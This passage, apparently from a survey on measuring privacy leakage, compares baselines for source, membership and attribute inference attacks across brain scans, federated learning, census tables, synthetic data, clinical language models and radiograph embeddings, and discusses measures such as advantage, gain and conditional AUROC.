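They also ran the comparison in reverse, selecting subsets of the two collections that the classifier scored similarly. The differences in topic and purpose then shrank, in one case from 13.05 percentage points to 1.57, close to the 1.27 expected between two random halves of the same collection. The classifier had evidently picked up the differences that the labels describe, along with others that the labels miss.

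Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, adjusted the baseline for age. Their brain scans came from more than 1,700 healthy people at 36 sites, some of which had scanned only children and others only adults, so a classifier could predict the site well by estimating age. They shuffled the site labels 5,000 times among people in the same five-year age band, retrained the classifier each time, and compared its balanced accuracy with the score on the true labels. Shuffling within bands leaves the link between age and site nearly intact, so a classifier that relied on age alone would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the true ones.

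Sometimes the source and the task are hard to separate even in principle. Fomin's 17 collections, counted after merging two similar ones, include six with only malicious prompts and five with only harmless ones, so recognising any of these eleven is enough to classify the prompt. When Fomin removed the 16 activation directions that best identified the collection, a detector of malicious prompts lost 1.75 points on collections it had not seen. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of what identifies a collection apparently also helps to recognise an attack.

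The site label may also be missing. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, tested whether chest X-ray vectors reveal the hospital, but their collection does not record it. As stand-ins, they used two fields from the way the files were organised, and they kept each patient's images on one side of the split. Linear classifiers could recover the stand-ins from the vectors. They describe this as recovery of a "source proxy", not identification of a hospital. Of the three ways they tried to suppress the signal, the one that reduced it most also did the most damage to the vectors' usefulness.

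### Testing a correction on the records that produced it

Researchers who combine brain scans from many sites usually try to remove the differences between scanners so that a disease classifier cannot rely on them. This is called harmonisation. Its purpose is accuracy, but it is the same operation as hiding the source of released data, and the natural test is whether a classifier can predict which site a scan came from.

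A widely used method, ComBat, treats each measurement *y*, such as the thickness of one region of the cortex, as the sum of a part *f* that depends on age and similar facts, a site-specific shift *γ*, and random variation that the site multiplies by a factor *δ*. After estimating all three from data, it computes

*y\** = (*y* − *f* − *γ*) / *δ* + *f*

Each site's measurements then have the same centre and spread, apart from differences due to age.

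The result depends heavily on which people supply the estimates. Serra and colleagues compared several choices, using five-fold cross-validation for the site classifiers. These are the median AUROCs over pairs of sites, for two selections of participants in each column:

| People used to estimate the correction | Shape of brain regions | Connections between regions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.99 |
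| All controls, including the test people | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.49 |
| A random four-fifths of the controls, including some test people | 0.50, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.52 |
| Only the controls in the training data | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.68, 0.66 |

If they had estimated the correction from everybody, which they describe as the usual practice, they would have concluded that the sites had become indistinguishable. When they estimated it without the test people, the classifier could still tell the sites apart to some degree. The version with four-fifths of the controls rules out that the last correction was worse only because it was estimated from fewer people.

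A correction that sets a site's average to zero can push the score below 0.5. Suppose a site has 100 people and the correction makes their average zero on some measurement. If the 80 people in the training data happen to average +0.1, the other 20 must average −0.4, because the total has to be zero. The classifier learns that this site's values are slightly high and is then tested on people whose values are low, so it is wrong more often than a coin toss.

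Marzi and colleagues confirmed the effect with simulated data, where they knew the true differences between sites. With 36 sites, random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.028. When they harmonised all the data before splitting it, a classifier scored 0.010 with 25 people per site and 0.021 with 250. When they estimated the harmonisation using only the training data, the classifier scored 0.027 and 0.028, which agrees with its results on separate people. The distortion is greatest for small sites, because each test person has more influence on the site's average.

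The clean correction brought the score down to chance in these simulations, but it left an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68 in Serra and colleagues' real scans. The simulated sites differed only by a shift and a change in spread, both of which ComBat removes. Real scanners probably also differ in other ways.

Even if hospitals fit the correction to everything they publish, the score with all the data describes only one kind of attacker, who knows the hospital for four-fifths of the records and applies an ordinary classifier to the rest. An attacker who understands the correction would reverse the ranking, which turns an AUROC of 0.41 into 0.59. The hospitals will also add new patients, whose vectors played no part in the fit, and for them the score from the training-only correction is the appropriate one.

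Marzi and colleagues count the site effect as removed by harmonisation if the classifier does not do significantly better on the true site labels than on shuffled ones. If it does, but scores significantly lower than on the uncorrected scans, they count the effect as reduced. The second criterion is sound, but the first is too lenient for privacy purposes. With few people, a real leak can easily fail to reach significance, so an interval around the score is more informative than a verdict of "removed".

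### Finding who held a training record

In federated learning, several participants, such as hospitals, train one model without sharing their records. A server sends them the current model, each hospital trains it further on its own records, and the server averages the returned models. The server therefore has access to each hospital's version of the model.

In *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021) showed how the server can use these versions to work out which participant held a given record. The server already has the record and knows that one of the participants trained on it. It computes the loss of each participant's version on the record, which is lower when the model predicts the correct label more confidently, and picks the participant with the smallest loss. The server follows the protocol, so the participants notice nothing.

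The rule follows from Bayes' theorem under certain assumptions about how training works. Let *λ* be the probability, before looking at the models, that participant *k* held the record. If the server knew everything about the other records, the probability after looking would be

*σ*( *g* + log( *λ* / (1 − *λ*) ) ),

where *σ* is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. The quantity *g* is the loss that models trained without the record would typically have on it, minus participant *k*'s loss, divided by a constant that reflects how random the training is. With ten equally likely participants, *λ* is 0.1. If *k*'s model does no better on the record than the others would, *g* is zero and the probability stays at 10%. If *g* is 2.2, the probability rises to 50%, and if *g* is 4.4, to 90%. Since a smaller loss always means a larger *g*, the best guess is the participant with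 the smallest loss.

To score the attack, Hu and colleagues drew 100 training records from each participant and counted how often the server identified the right participant. They did this in each of 20 training rounds and reported the highest success rate. A real attacker would not know which round was best, so this figure is somewhat optimistic.

*Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack to servers that receive gradients, or predictions on a public dataset, instead of whole models. When participants shared their models, the success rate reached 67.1%, against 10% for random guessing. The attack worked best when the participants' models were overfitted, meaning they did much better on their own training records than on new ones. The models overfitted mainly because participants held different kinds of data.

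That last finding is again hard to interpret because hospitals treat different patients. If only one hospital treats children, its model will probably have the smallest loss on any child's record, whether or not the hospital trained on it. To tell whether the loss is small because the model was trained on that record or on similar ones, an evaluator could run the same attack on records that each participant kept out of training. If the server assigns these to the right participant just as often, the attack reveals which kinds of patients each participant treats, which may still be sensitive, but nothing about the individual record.

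### Finding who contributed to a model

Sometimes the attacker has other records from the same person or organisation, but not the ones used in training. *Data Origin Inference in Machine Learning* presents a method for this case, intended for developers who want to find gaps in a model's training data. The developer has the model, including its internal layers, and wants to know whether, for example, a certain reviewer's texts helped to train it. The method has five steps:

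1. Take a separate dataset with other reviewers and divide them into a group that will contribute and a group that will not.
2. Train a "shadow" model, a stand-in for the real one, on some of the texts by the contributing group, and keep the rest of their texts back.
3. Run the unused texts of both groups through the shadow model and record the output of one of its layers.
4. Divide each reviewer's outputs into groups, called bags, and summarise each bag by statistics such as the mean, the spread and several percentiles.
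5. Train a classifier to tell from these summaries whether the reviewer contributed, then apply it to the real model's outputs on texts by the reviewer in question.

The method works without the original records because it uses bags of reviews. One unseen review by a contributor may look much like a stranger's, but a slight difference that recurs over many reviews shows up in their statistics. Accuracy rose with bag size, and ordinary membership inference, which amounts to using a bag of one, did significantly worse.

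The best accuracy across the layers tried was 98.96% for review authors, 94.56% for users who had taken photographs with their phones, 91.89% for businesses, 86.09% for counties in census data, 84.18% for films and 82.19% for restaurants. (The lowest figure is 83.19% in the paper's summary.) An attacker would not know in advance which layer was best. With the last layer only, accuracy for businesses fell to 83.81%.

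Both groups of reviewers used in training come from the same separate dataset, so the classifier cannot succeed by learning to tell datasets apart. Many tests of membership inference lack this precaution.

### Membership tests that only tell datasets apart

In a sound membership test, members and non-members come from the same source, and a random draw decides which records the model trains on. If a large model's training data are secret or include most of the available material, there may be no held-out records from that source. Researchers then collect non-members afterwards, and if these differ from the members, an attack can score well by detecting the difference, even if the model reveals nothing about membership.

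*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrated this with attacks that never use the model. These attacks beat the best reported attack on each of eight published test collections. Four examples are below. The first measure is the share of members found when the attack wrongly labels only a small, fixed share of non-members as members.

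| Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 | Pages on events from after the start of 2023 | Members found, 5% wrongly accused | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that a model had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Research preprints from before March 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | Members found, 1% wrongly accused | 5.9% | 10.6% |
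| Research preprints from February 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | Members found, 1% wrongly accused | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For Wikipedia, Das and colleagues extracted all the dates in a passage and guessed "member" if none was later than 2022, which found 52.3% of the members. They also used a classifier based only on which words occur. For the preprints, they guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, and this rule never labelled a non-member as a member. In the book collection, a classifier could also have recognised an author's characters, but the blind attack still had an AUROC of 0.803 when they kept each author's books on one side of the split.

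The results are more damaging to some of the eight collections than to others. When February preprints were compared with March preprints, both attacks found barely more than the 1% that blind guessing finds, so that collection is nearly clean. But on Wikipedia pages, a published attack on a model found fewer than half as many members as a word count did.

When a blind attack outperforms the published attacks, the test is inconclusive about whether the model leaks its training data, because the published attacks may have been using the same cues less efficiently. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models with a known random split between training data and held-out data. Where that is impossible, a blind attack trained on the same records at least shows how much of the score can be achieved without access to the model.

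Membership tests on medical vectors can go wrong in the same way. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) asked whether an encoder of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, reveals who was in its training data. They trained four types of encoder on five public collections, one collection at a time. Each encoder was trained on nearly everyone in its collection, so they took the non-members from the other four collections.

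Their strongest attack works directly on vectors. It averages all of a person's vectors into one, finds the five nearest among people the attacker knows to be members, and treats a small distance as a sign of membership. Two of the encoder types learn by placing altered copies of the same recording close together. Against these, the attack had an AUROC of 1.000 on two of the collections and between 0.66 and 0.75 on the other three. Against the other two encoder types, which learn by filling in missing stretches of a recording, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.75.

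Every member in such a test comes from one collection and every non-member from another, so the attack may only have recognised the collection. The collections differ in equipment, in the patients' diseases and in how often the device took a measurement, which ranges from 128 to 1,000 times a second. Wang and colleagues converted everything to 250 measurements a second, but the difference remains because a recording made at 128 measurements a second cannot capture variation faster than 64 cycles a second, and the conversion does not restore it.

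Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may confuse participation in training with characteristics of the dataset. They reply that recognising a contributing institution is itself a privacy risk. That is true, but the perfect scores are then evidence that a record's origin can be inferred, not that training on these people left a trace in the encoder. A control would be to repeat the attack with an encoder trained on a different collection. If the score stays near 1.000, it does not depend on the encoder having been trained on the "members".

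The two collections with perfect scores are also very small. One consists of 215,177 ten-second windows that start every five seconds, which comes to about 300 hours, or some 15 patients recorded for 20 hours each. The other can hold at most about 20 recordings of 24 hours or more. Wang and colleagues split these people again into one group whose vectors the attacker knows, one for setting the threshold and one for testing, leaving only a handful for testing. With three members and three non-members, a random ranking separates the two groups perfectly one time in 20.

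The four perfect scores are unlikely to be luck, but the tests are too small to distinguish an attack that always works from one that works most of the time. They also include too few non-members to show that an attack wrongly identifies only 1% of people as members, the rate at which Wang and colleagues set their threshold.

The small collections may also be easier to attack for a reason unrelated to memorisation. The attack looks for people who resemble known members, and a small group recorded on the same equipment with similar conditions will sit close together in the vector space. The largest collection has roughly 130 people with high blood pressure, who vary more, so a new member may be no closer to the known ones than a stranger is. The attack scored at most 0.69 on that collection.

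## How much of an attack's success could be had without the release?

Das and colleagues found that attacks that never used a model could beat the published membership attacks on it. Attribute inference has the same problem, because an attacker can often guess a private fact from public ones. A correct guess counts as a leak only if the release helped the attacker make it.

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) gives the example of an anonymised dataset about people's jobs. An attacker uses it to infer the sex of each construction worker and is right 98% of the time. If 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker has just answered "man" every time and has learned nothing about anyone. An evaluator who compares the 98% with a coin toss will see a serious breach, and the owner may needlessly withhold useful data.

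### Three baselines

The weakest baseline is to guess the commonest value for everybody, such as "no tube", which is right for 92.6% of the radiographs.

Imputation, which means guessing the most probable value given the other facts known about the person, usually does better. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) point out in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that survey researchers have studied ways of filling gaps in their data since the 1970s without regarding it as a privacy issue. A patient who spent a week in intensive care is more likely to have had a chest tube than one who came for a check-up, and a control attacker that gets such facts but no vectors shows how much can be inferred from them alone. The diagnosis is also such a fact, but it needs separate treatment because the release is meant to reveal it.

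The left-out baseline is how well the same inference works on people whose records were left out of the release. Nothing in the release describes these people individually, so the attacker can succeed only through patterns that hold across the population. This baseline is usually the strongest because the attacker may learn some of those patterns from the release itself.

If the organisation releases a trained model or a set of statistics, the evaluator has to leave out the person's record. For the hospital's vectors, the evaluator has to leave out the patient's own vector, while the attacker keeps everyone else's. If the hospital also trained its encoder on these patients, it needs another encoder trained without them.

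Francis wants this baseline to be as strong as possible. The evaluator should train the best available predictor on the unprotected records of everyone except the target, whether or not a real attacker could get them. Protection usually degrades data, so a baseline computed from protected records would be too weak and would make the attack look more harmful than it is.

### Advantage and gain

An evaluator can express the attack's lead over a baseline in two ways. The additive advantage is the attack's success rate minus the baseline's. The multiplicative gain is

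log2( attack success / baseline success ),

measured in bits. A gain of one bit means that the attack is right twice as often as the baseline, and a gain of zero means that it does no better.

In an invented example, 70% of patients share the most common value of a private attribute. Imputing the value from their other known attributes is right for 73% of patients, and an attack on their vectors is right for 74%. The attack has an advantage of 4 points (a gain of 0.08 bits) over always guessing the most common value, but only 1 point (0.02 bits) over imputation. Most of the apparent leak disappears when imputation is the baseline. In a test on 1,000 patients, that 1 point is a net difference of ten patients, which might be due to chance.

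### The warfarin formula

Warfarin is a blood thinner that is hard to dose. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right amount depends partly on two genes. Researchers publish formulas that predict a patient's dose from these genes, age, weight and other facts. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) asked whether someone who knows a patient's dose and background could use such a formula to infer which versions of the genes the patient has.

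The attacker completes the patient's record with every possible combination of gene version and other unknown values, then runs each completed record through the formula to predict a dose. A record gets more weight the closer its predicted dose is to the real one and the more common its values are. The attacker then guesses the gene version with the largest total weight.

For one gene, always guessing the most common version was right for 36% of patients. The attack was right for up to 58%, about 5 points below a regression trained specifically to predict that gene. For the other gene, always guessing the most common version was right for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the regression was more accurate.

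Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the formula to 2,644 patients and held back 853. The attack on the first gene was only 3 points less accurate on the held-back patients than on the fitted ones. Its gain was therefore about 0.08 bits over its accuracy on held-back patients, compared with 0.69 bits over guessing the most common value. Most of the 22-point gain came from biology, because the gene affects every patient's dose, which makes the dose a clue to the gene.

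Francis concludes that the original study was wrong about the formula's privacy risk. That is a little harsh, because Fredrikson and colleagues reported the 3 points and called them a leak about the patients in the data. They also split the data in 100 other ways and found that the patients used for fitting were easier to attack on average. But they gave more prominence to the 22 points, which matters when someone has to decide how much protection is worth. They tested formulas fitted with added random noise, and in simulated clinical trials the amounts of noise that stopped the attack raised the risk of death or other bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1.26. If the aim is to protect the patients who contributed data, the hospital should weigh that added risk against the 3 points.

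### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau publishes tables that count the residents of small areas, called blocks, by age, sex, race and ethnicity. In 2019 John Abowd of the Bureau reported an attack on its 2010 tables. The attack combined the tables to reconstruct individual records, correctly for 46% of the population. Linking those records to public data correctly re-identified 17% of the population.

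Francis, who took part in the dispute that followed, recounts the critics' side. In 2021, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper showed that filling in records at random from national statistics gave reconstructions of similar quality. That year, in response to a lawsuit by Alabama, Abowd reported how well the attack could infer a person's race and ethnicity from their block, age and sex. Francis replied in 2022 that assigning everyone on a block its majority race and ethnicity was more precise and found more people.

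The majority comes from the census tables, so this guess depends on a release. But it works just as well on someone who never filled in the form, because one missing person rarely changes a block's majority. It is therefore an easy-to-compute version of the left-out baseline.

In a 2023 revision of their analysis, Abowd and colleagues stopped counting people as exposed if they belonged to the majority race and ethnicity on their block. For everyone else, they compared the attack with random guesses drawn from the mix of minorities on the block. The attack could infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or more than 900,000 people. Guessing the block's majority would be wrong for all of them. Abowd and colleagues also outlined a proper left-out baseline but did not run it because it required too much computing.

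The privacy consultant Ted defends the Bureau in *Research highlights*. The revised paper showed that for 70% of blocks only one set of records is consistent with the tables, so an attacker can reconstruct the records of 97 million people with certainty. This answers Ruggles and Van Riper well, since an attacker who fills in records at random never learns which ones are right. It answers Francis less well, because many of the 97 million presumably belong to their block's majority, and a neighbour could have guessed their race anyway.

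Race may also be the wrong fact to test. Ted cites work by Os Keyes and Abraham Flaxman, who showed that an attacker could expose transgender people by reconstructing records from two successive releases and looking for people whose reported gender changed. A baseline that always guesses the most common value, "no change", would expose none of them.

### Attacks that only impute

Jayaraman and Evans suspected that many published attribute attacks on trained models were really doing imputation. They tested this with 1.68 million US census records and 925,128 Texas hospital records. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each source. The census network predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000, and the hospital network predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had.

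The attacker knows everything about a person in the training data except one fact. The attacker tries each possible value of that fact, puts the completed record into the network, and picks the value that makes the network most confident in the correct prediction. A stronger version multiplies this confidence by the probability that imputation gives each value. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Missing fact | Commonest value | Imputation | Network's confidence | Confidence times imputation |
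|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, census | 52 | 59 | 63 | 64 |
| Race, census | 78 | 82 | 6 | 83 |
| Gender, hospital | 62 | 66 | 62 | 68 |
| Ethnicity, hospital | 72 | 72 | 64 | 74 |

In three of the four cases, the network's confidence alone did no better than always guessing the most common value, and combining it with imputation beat imputation alone by only 1 or 2 points. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that these attacks succeed mainly by imputing, and that their success does not depend on whether the person was in the training data. The fourth case, gender in the census data, fits their conclusion less well, because the attack beat imputation by 5 points and the results varied by less than a point between runs.

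They then identified two situations in which access to the network does matter. One is when the attacker needs to find only some of the people with a rare value, which average accuracy hides. The other is when the attacker has few records to learn from. To test both, they had attackers pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from data in which about 28% of patients were Hispanic. One attacker, who could look inside the network, found the ten neurons whose activity was most closely related to Hispanic ethnicity in the attacker's own labelled records, then ranked patients by those neurons' activity.

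With 5,000 labelled records, imputation got about 62 of its 100 choices right and the attack on the neurons got about 64. With 50 records, imputation got about 24 right, worse than choosing at random, and the attack got about 50. The attack's gain over imputation was 0.05 bits with 5,000 records and 1.06 bits with 50. With so few records, the attacker lacked knowledge of the population and got it from the network.

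Whether that second result is a leak depends on the baseline. Francis would compare the 50 correct choices with the best prediction anyone could make from everybody else's records. That prediction was right at least 62 times, so he would find no loss of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans consider the result a serious risk because real attackers often have little data. A hospital rarely knows how much data its attackers hold, so it should report the gain over both a weak and a strong imputer.

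The argument that attackers only impute the missing value is weaker for released vectors than for trained models. An attacker who queries a network has to guess the value and see how the network responds. But the hospital computes each released vector from the patient's own radiograph, so the vector can reveal a tube that nothing else about the patient would suggest.

### Leaving a person out on purpose

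Synthetic data consists of artificial records from a generator, a model trained to imitate a real dataset. Its sellers often present it as anonymous because no artificial record belongs to a real person. To test that claim, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, made the left-out comparison into a game that a computer can play many times:

1. The attacker chooses a target.
2. The data holder draws other people's records at random and tosses a coin to decide whether to add the target's record or a stranger's.
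3. The data holder trains a generator on these records and gives the attacker either its synthetic records or the real ones.
4. The attacker guesses whether the target was in the data. In another version, the attacker knows all but one of the target's attributes and guesses the missing one.

In the attribute version, the advantage is the attacker's rate of correct guesses when the target is in the data, minus the rate when the target is not. Stadler and colleagues subtract the advantage with synthetic records from the advantage with real ones. They call the result "privacy gain", and a high value means the synthetic data protects the target well.

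In the membership version, targets chosen at random were almost perfectly protected, but outliers often were not. One generator's synthetic data gave almost no protection to one patient with unusual values.

An evaluator has to look at the attacker's advantage itself, because privacy gain can be low even when the synthetic data hasn't failed. This happened for one target when the attacker tried to infer race from the Texas hospital records. The attacker could guess the patient's race almost as well when the patient was left out, so the advantage was already small with the real records and the synthetic data had little to protect.

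Every round of the game needs a new generator, which makes it slow. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, proposed a cheaper holdout method. The data holder splits the original records at random into a training set and a control set, and trains one generator on the training set only. The same attack then targets people from both sets, and the risk is

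*R* = (*r*train − *r*control) / (1 − *r*control),

where each *r* is the attack's success rate on that set. The denominator is the most that a perfect attacker could add to the control rate. If the attack is right about 90 of 100 people in the training set and 80 of 100 in the control set, *R* is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5.

With so few people, that 0.5 is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94% for the training set and from 71% to 87% for the control set, by the formula Giomi and colleagues use for their error margins. They therefore attack thousands of people. They also run a third attack that guesses at random. If the main attack does no better, they discard its result, because a badly built attack would otherwise show up as "no risk".

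They criticise the game for testing a few hand-picked outliers, and for not separating privacy violations from what the attacker learns about the population. The first criticism has some merit, but an average over thousands of random targets would barely change if one patient were badly exposed. The second is hard to accept for attribute inference, because the game's advantage already subtracts the attacker's success on a left-out target.

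*R* also ranks attacks differently from advantage and gain. In each of these invented cases, the attack leads its baseline by one point:

| Baseline success | Attack success | Advantage | Gain | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 1.00 bit | 0.01 |
| 73% | 74% | 1 point | 0.02 bits | 0.04 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point | 0.01 bits | 0.50 |

Gain is large when the right answer was almost impossible to guess without the release. *R* is large when the baseline fails for only a few people, such as the women among the construction workers, and the attack finds many of them. If an evaluator reports both success rates, readers can compute whichever measure they prefer.

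The holdout method also works on releases with one row per person, which are closer to the hospital's vectors. In *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, Kohli and Blumenstock (2024) added noise to descriptions of people's phone use that aid programmes and lenders rely on, then applied the method. Their attacker knows some of a person's original numbers, finds the closest row in the release and uses it to guess the rest. A guess counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true number. They adjust the result using the holdout comparison and report the protection of the most exposed column.

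### Sensitive diagnoses from a language model

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, 2026) applied the left-out baseline to a language model they had trained further on 378,035 notes from family doctors. They picked six diagnoses whose disclosure could do real harm, including HIV and abortion. For each diagnosis, they assembled four groups of 100 patients, one for each combination of having the diagnosis or not and being in the training data or not. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes.

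The attacker gives the model some facts about a patient and has it write a clinical note. A second language model then classifies whether the note discloses the diagnosis. When the attacker knew only public facts such as age, gender and occupation, the average AUROC was 0.528 both for patients in the training data and for patients left out of it, so the little that the attacker could infer came from general patterns.

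The AUROC rose to 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV when the attacker knew the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location. A billing clerk or a relative who has seen an appointment reminder would know all of this. The same attack on left-out patients scored only about 0.62 for abortion and 0.50 for HIV, which is 0.29 and 0.32 lower, so imputation cannot explain the result. The difference averaged 0.223 across the six diagnoses.

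These scores cover only the notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV. The model had also learned from notes with names, and it might have revealed less if Ronaghi and colleagues had removed the names first.

### People who were never in the data

The left-out baseline does not count what an attacker can infer about people outside the dataset. Jayaraman and Evans, citing the computer scientist Graham Cormode, object that a release that makes guesses about a person more accurate is a privacy risk whether or not that person's record was in it. For example, an attacker who has the formula and knows a warfarin patient's dose can name the patient's version of the gene correctly about 55% of the time instead of 36%, even if the patient took no part in the study.

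The opposite view underlies differential privacy, a guarantee that a release would look almost the same if any one person's record were different. On this view, as Kohli and Blumenstock describe it, learning about a population does not violate privacy as long as the release does not reveal too much about any individual. Otherwise a study that linked smoking to cancer would violate the privacy of every smoker. Francis accepts the same principle for outsiders who are independent of the people in the data. A patient's brother is not genetically independent of the patient, so leaving out only the patient's record would understate what a genetic release reveals about the family.

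The two views suit different decisions. A patient deciding whether to let the hospital use a radiograph wants to know how much difference that one image makes, which the left-out baseline measures. A hospital deciding whether to publish at all should compare the release with publishing nothing and count what attackers learn about everyone, including outsiders.

The comparisons can disagree even when the protection works as designed. With strong differential privacy, the warfarin attack was no more accurate for patients in the data than for those left out, but it still predicted the first gene correctly about 5 percentage points more often than guessing the most common value did. Jayaraman and Evans also found that differential privacy did not stop their attack on the neurons, because it hides individual records and the attack relied on patterns that many records share.

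## How much does the release reveal beyond its authorised task?

In the Dunedin radiographs, 39.2% of the images with a pneumothorax show a chest tube, compared with 1.1% of the rest. Anyone who learns from the release that a patient has a pneumothorax therefore also learns that the patient may well have had a tube. The hospital wants recipients to be able to make the diagnosis, so it cannot prevent this inference and can only limit what the vectors reveal beyond it.

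### What the diagnosis gives away

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call the unavoidable part "fundamental leakage". They define it as the accuracy of the best attacker who sees only the task label (the diagnosis, in the hospital's case). Conditional leakage is whatever the release adds, measured as the attacker's gain, in bits, from having the vector as well as the label.

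Accuracy is a poor measure of how much the diagnosis reveals about chest tubes. The diagnosis raises the chance of a tube from about 1% to 39%, but because that is still below 50%, the most accurate guess remains "no tube" for every patient, and knowing the diagnosis doesn't improve accuracy.

AUROC does register the difference. He and colleagues work out the highest AUROC that an attacker can reach from the task label alone and call it the imputation ceiling:

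AUROC = 1/2 + |*b*| / 2

Here *b* is the share of tube images that show a pneumothorax (0.88) minus the share of other images that do (0.11). That makes *b* about 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. The formula follows from drawing one image with a tube and one without, and ranking the image with a pneumothorax higher:

| Which of the two images shows a pneumothorax? | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|
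| Only the one with the tube | 78.4% | 1 |
| Both or neither | 20.2% | 1/2 (a tie) |
| Only the one without the tube | 1.3% | 0 |

The credits add up to 0.886. If tubes were less common in patients with the diagnosis than in those without it, *b* would be negative and the attacker would rank the images in the opposite order, so the formula ignores the sign of *b*.

If the vectors add no information beyond the diagnosis, no attack can beat the ceiling, whether or not the attacker also sees the diagnosis. A score above the ceiling, such as the 0.934 for the attack on the unprotected vectors, therefore shows conditional leakage. A score below the ceiling does not show whether there is conditional leakage.

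Inference up to the ceiling may be legally harmless, but patients may still object to it. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines disregard inferences from general knowledge, such as how doctors treat a collapsed lung. In one collection of face photographs discussed by Stadler and colleagues, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male". Somebody who agrees to let a service rate their looks may not expect to reveal their gender too. Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers measure the fundamental leakage of especially sensitive attributes and tell people the result. A hospital that finds the ceiling too high has to reconsider the task, because altering the vectors cannot lower what a correct diagnosis reveals.

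### Comparing patients with the same diagnosis

To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues compare only images with the same diagnosis. They compute the attack's AUROC separately for images with and without a pneumothorax, then average the two, weighting each by its number of pairs. An attack that only recognises the diagnosis has a conditional AUROC of 0.5, because both images in every pair have the same diagnosis.

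The conditional AUROC weights each group by its number of pairs. In the whole collection, the images with a pneumothorax supply 1,253 × 1,943 pairs, about 2.4 million, and the images without one supply 170 × 15,871, about 2.7 million. More than half of the conditional AUROC therefore depends on how the attack ranks 170 images. The average can also hide a group in which the attack does very well, so the hospital should publish the AUROC for each group as well as the average.

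The attacker in this test sees the true diagnosis next to the vector, and a small invented example shows why that can matter. Let *W* be the task label and *Z* the private attribute, both decided by independent tosses of a fair coin. The release is a single number *E*, which is 1 if *W* and *Z* differ and 0 if they are the same (in logical notation, *E* = *W* XOR *Z*):

| *W* | *Z* | *E* |
|---|---|---|
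| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only *E* = 1 knows that the record is in the second or third row, but *Z* is 1 in one of those rows and 0 in the other. The best attack on *E* alone scores 0.5. The task label *W* alone is no more useful, because it is independent of *Z*, so the imputation ceiling is also 0.5. But someone who has both *E* and *W* can determine *Z* with certainty. For example, if *E* is 1 and *W* is 0, then *Z* must be 1.

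Nobody would publish this *E*, because by itself it doesn't predict *W* either. But a real release often includes task labels, because recipients need labelled examples to train a detector. Some combination of the hundreds of numbers in a vector could also behave like *E*.

### Why a score below the ceiling proves nothing

For a given set of attack scores, the ordinary AUROC is a weighted average of the share of pairs ranked correctly in two groups. In the radiographs, pairs with the same diagnosis get 20% of the weight and pairs with different diagnoses get 80%. Ranking by diagnosis alone gets half of the same-diagnosis pairs and 98% of the different-diagnosis pairs right, which gives the ceiling of 0.886. A hypothetical attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis and has to work from altered vectors might rank 77% of the same-diagnosis pairs and 81% of the different-diagnosis pairs correctly,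 for an overall AUROC of 0.80. That is well below the ceiling, yet this attacker can often tell which of two patients with the same diagnosis had a tube.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, describe a system that turns a photograph of a face into a vector and sends it over a noisy channel. The receiver should learn whether the person is smiling, but not whether the person is a man or a woman. An attacker who knows only whether the person is smiling can guess their sex with 58.0% accuracy. The attack on the vectors guessed it with 54.8% accuracy, and Eid and colleagues conclude that the vectors reveal no more about sex than the smile prediction does.

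The paper's own figures undermine that conclusion. Another attack, which saw only the system's smile prediction, was right 57.4% of the time. The system computes this prediction from the vector, so a well-trained attack on the vector should do at least as well. The attack that scored 54.8% was probably weak. Without any privacy mechanism, the attacker scored about 56.9% on the system's vectors, which is also below 58.0%, so the unprotected vectors would have passed the same comparison.

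### What a linear eraser guarantees

He and colleagues' main experiment tests a protection called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier, such as logistic regression, can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for people with and without the attribute. Belrose and colleagues call such vectors linearly guarded.

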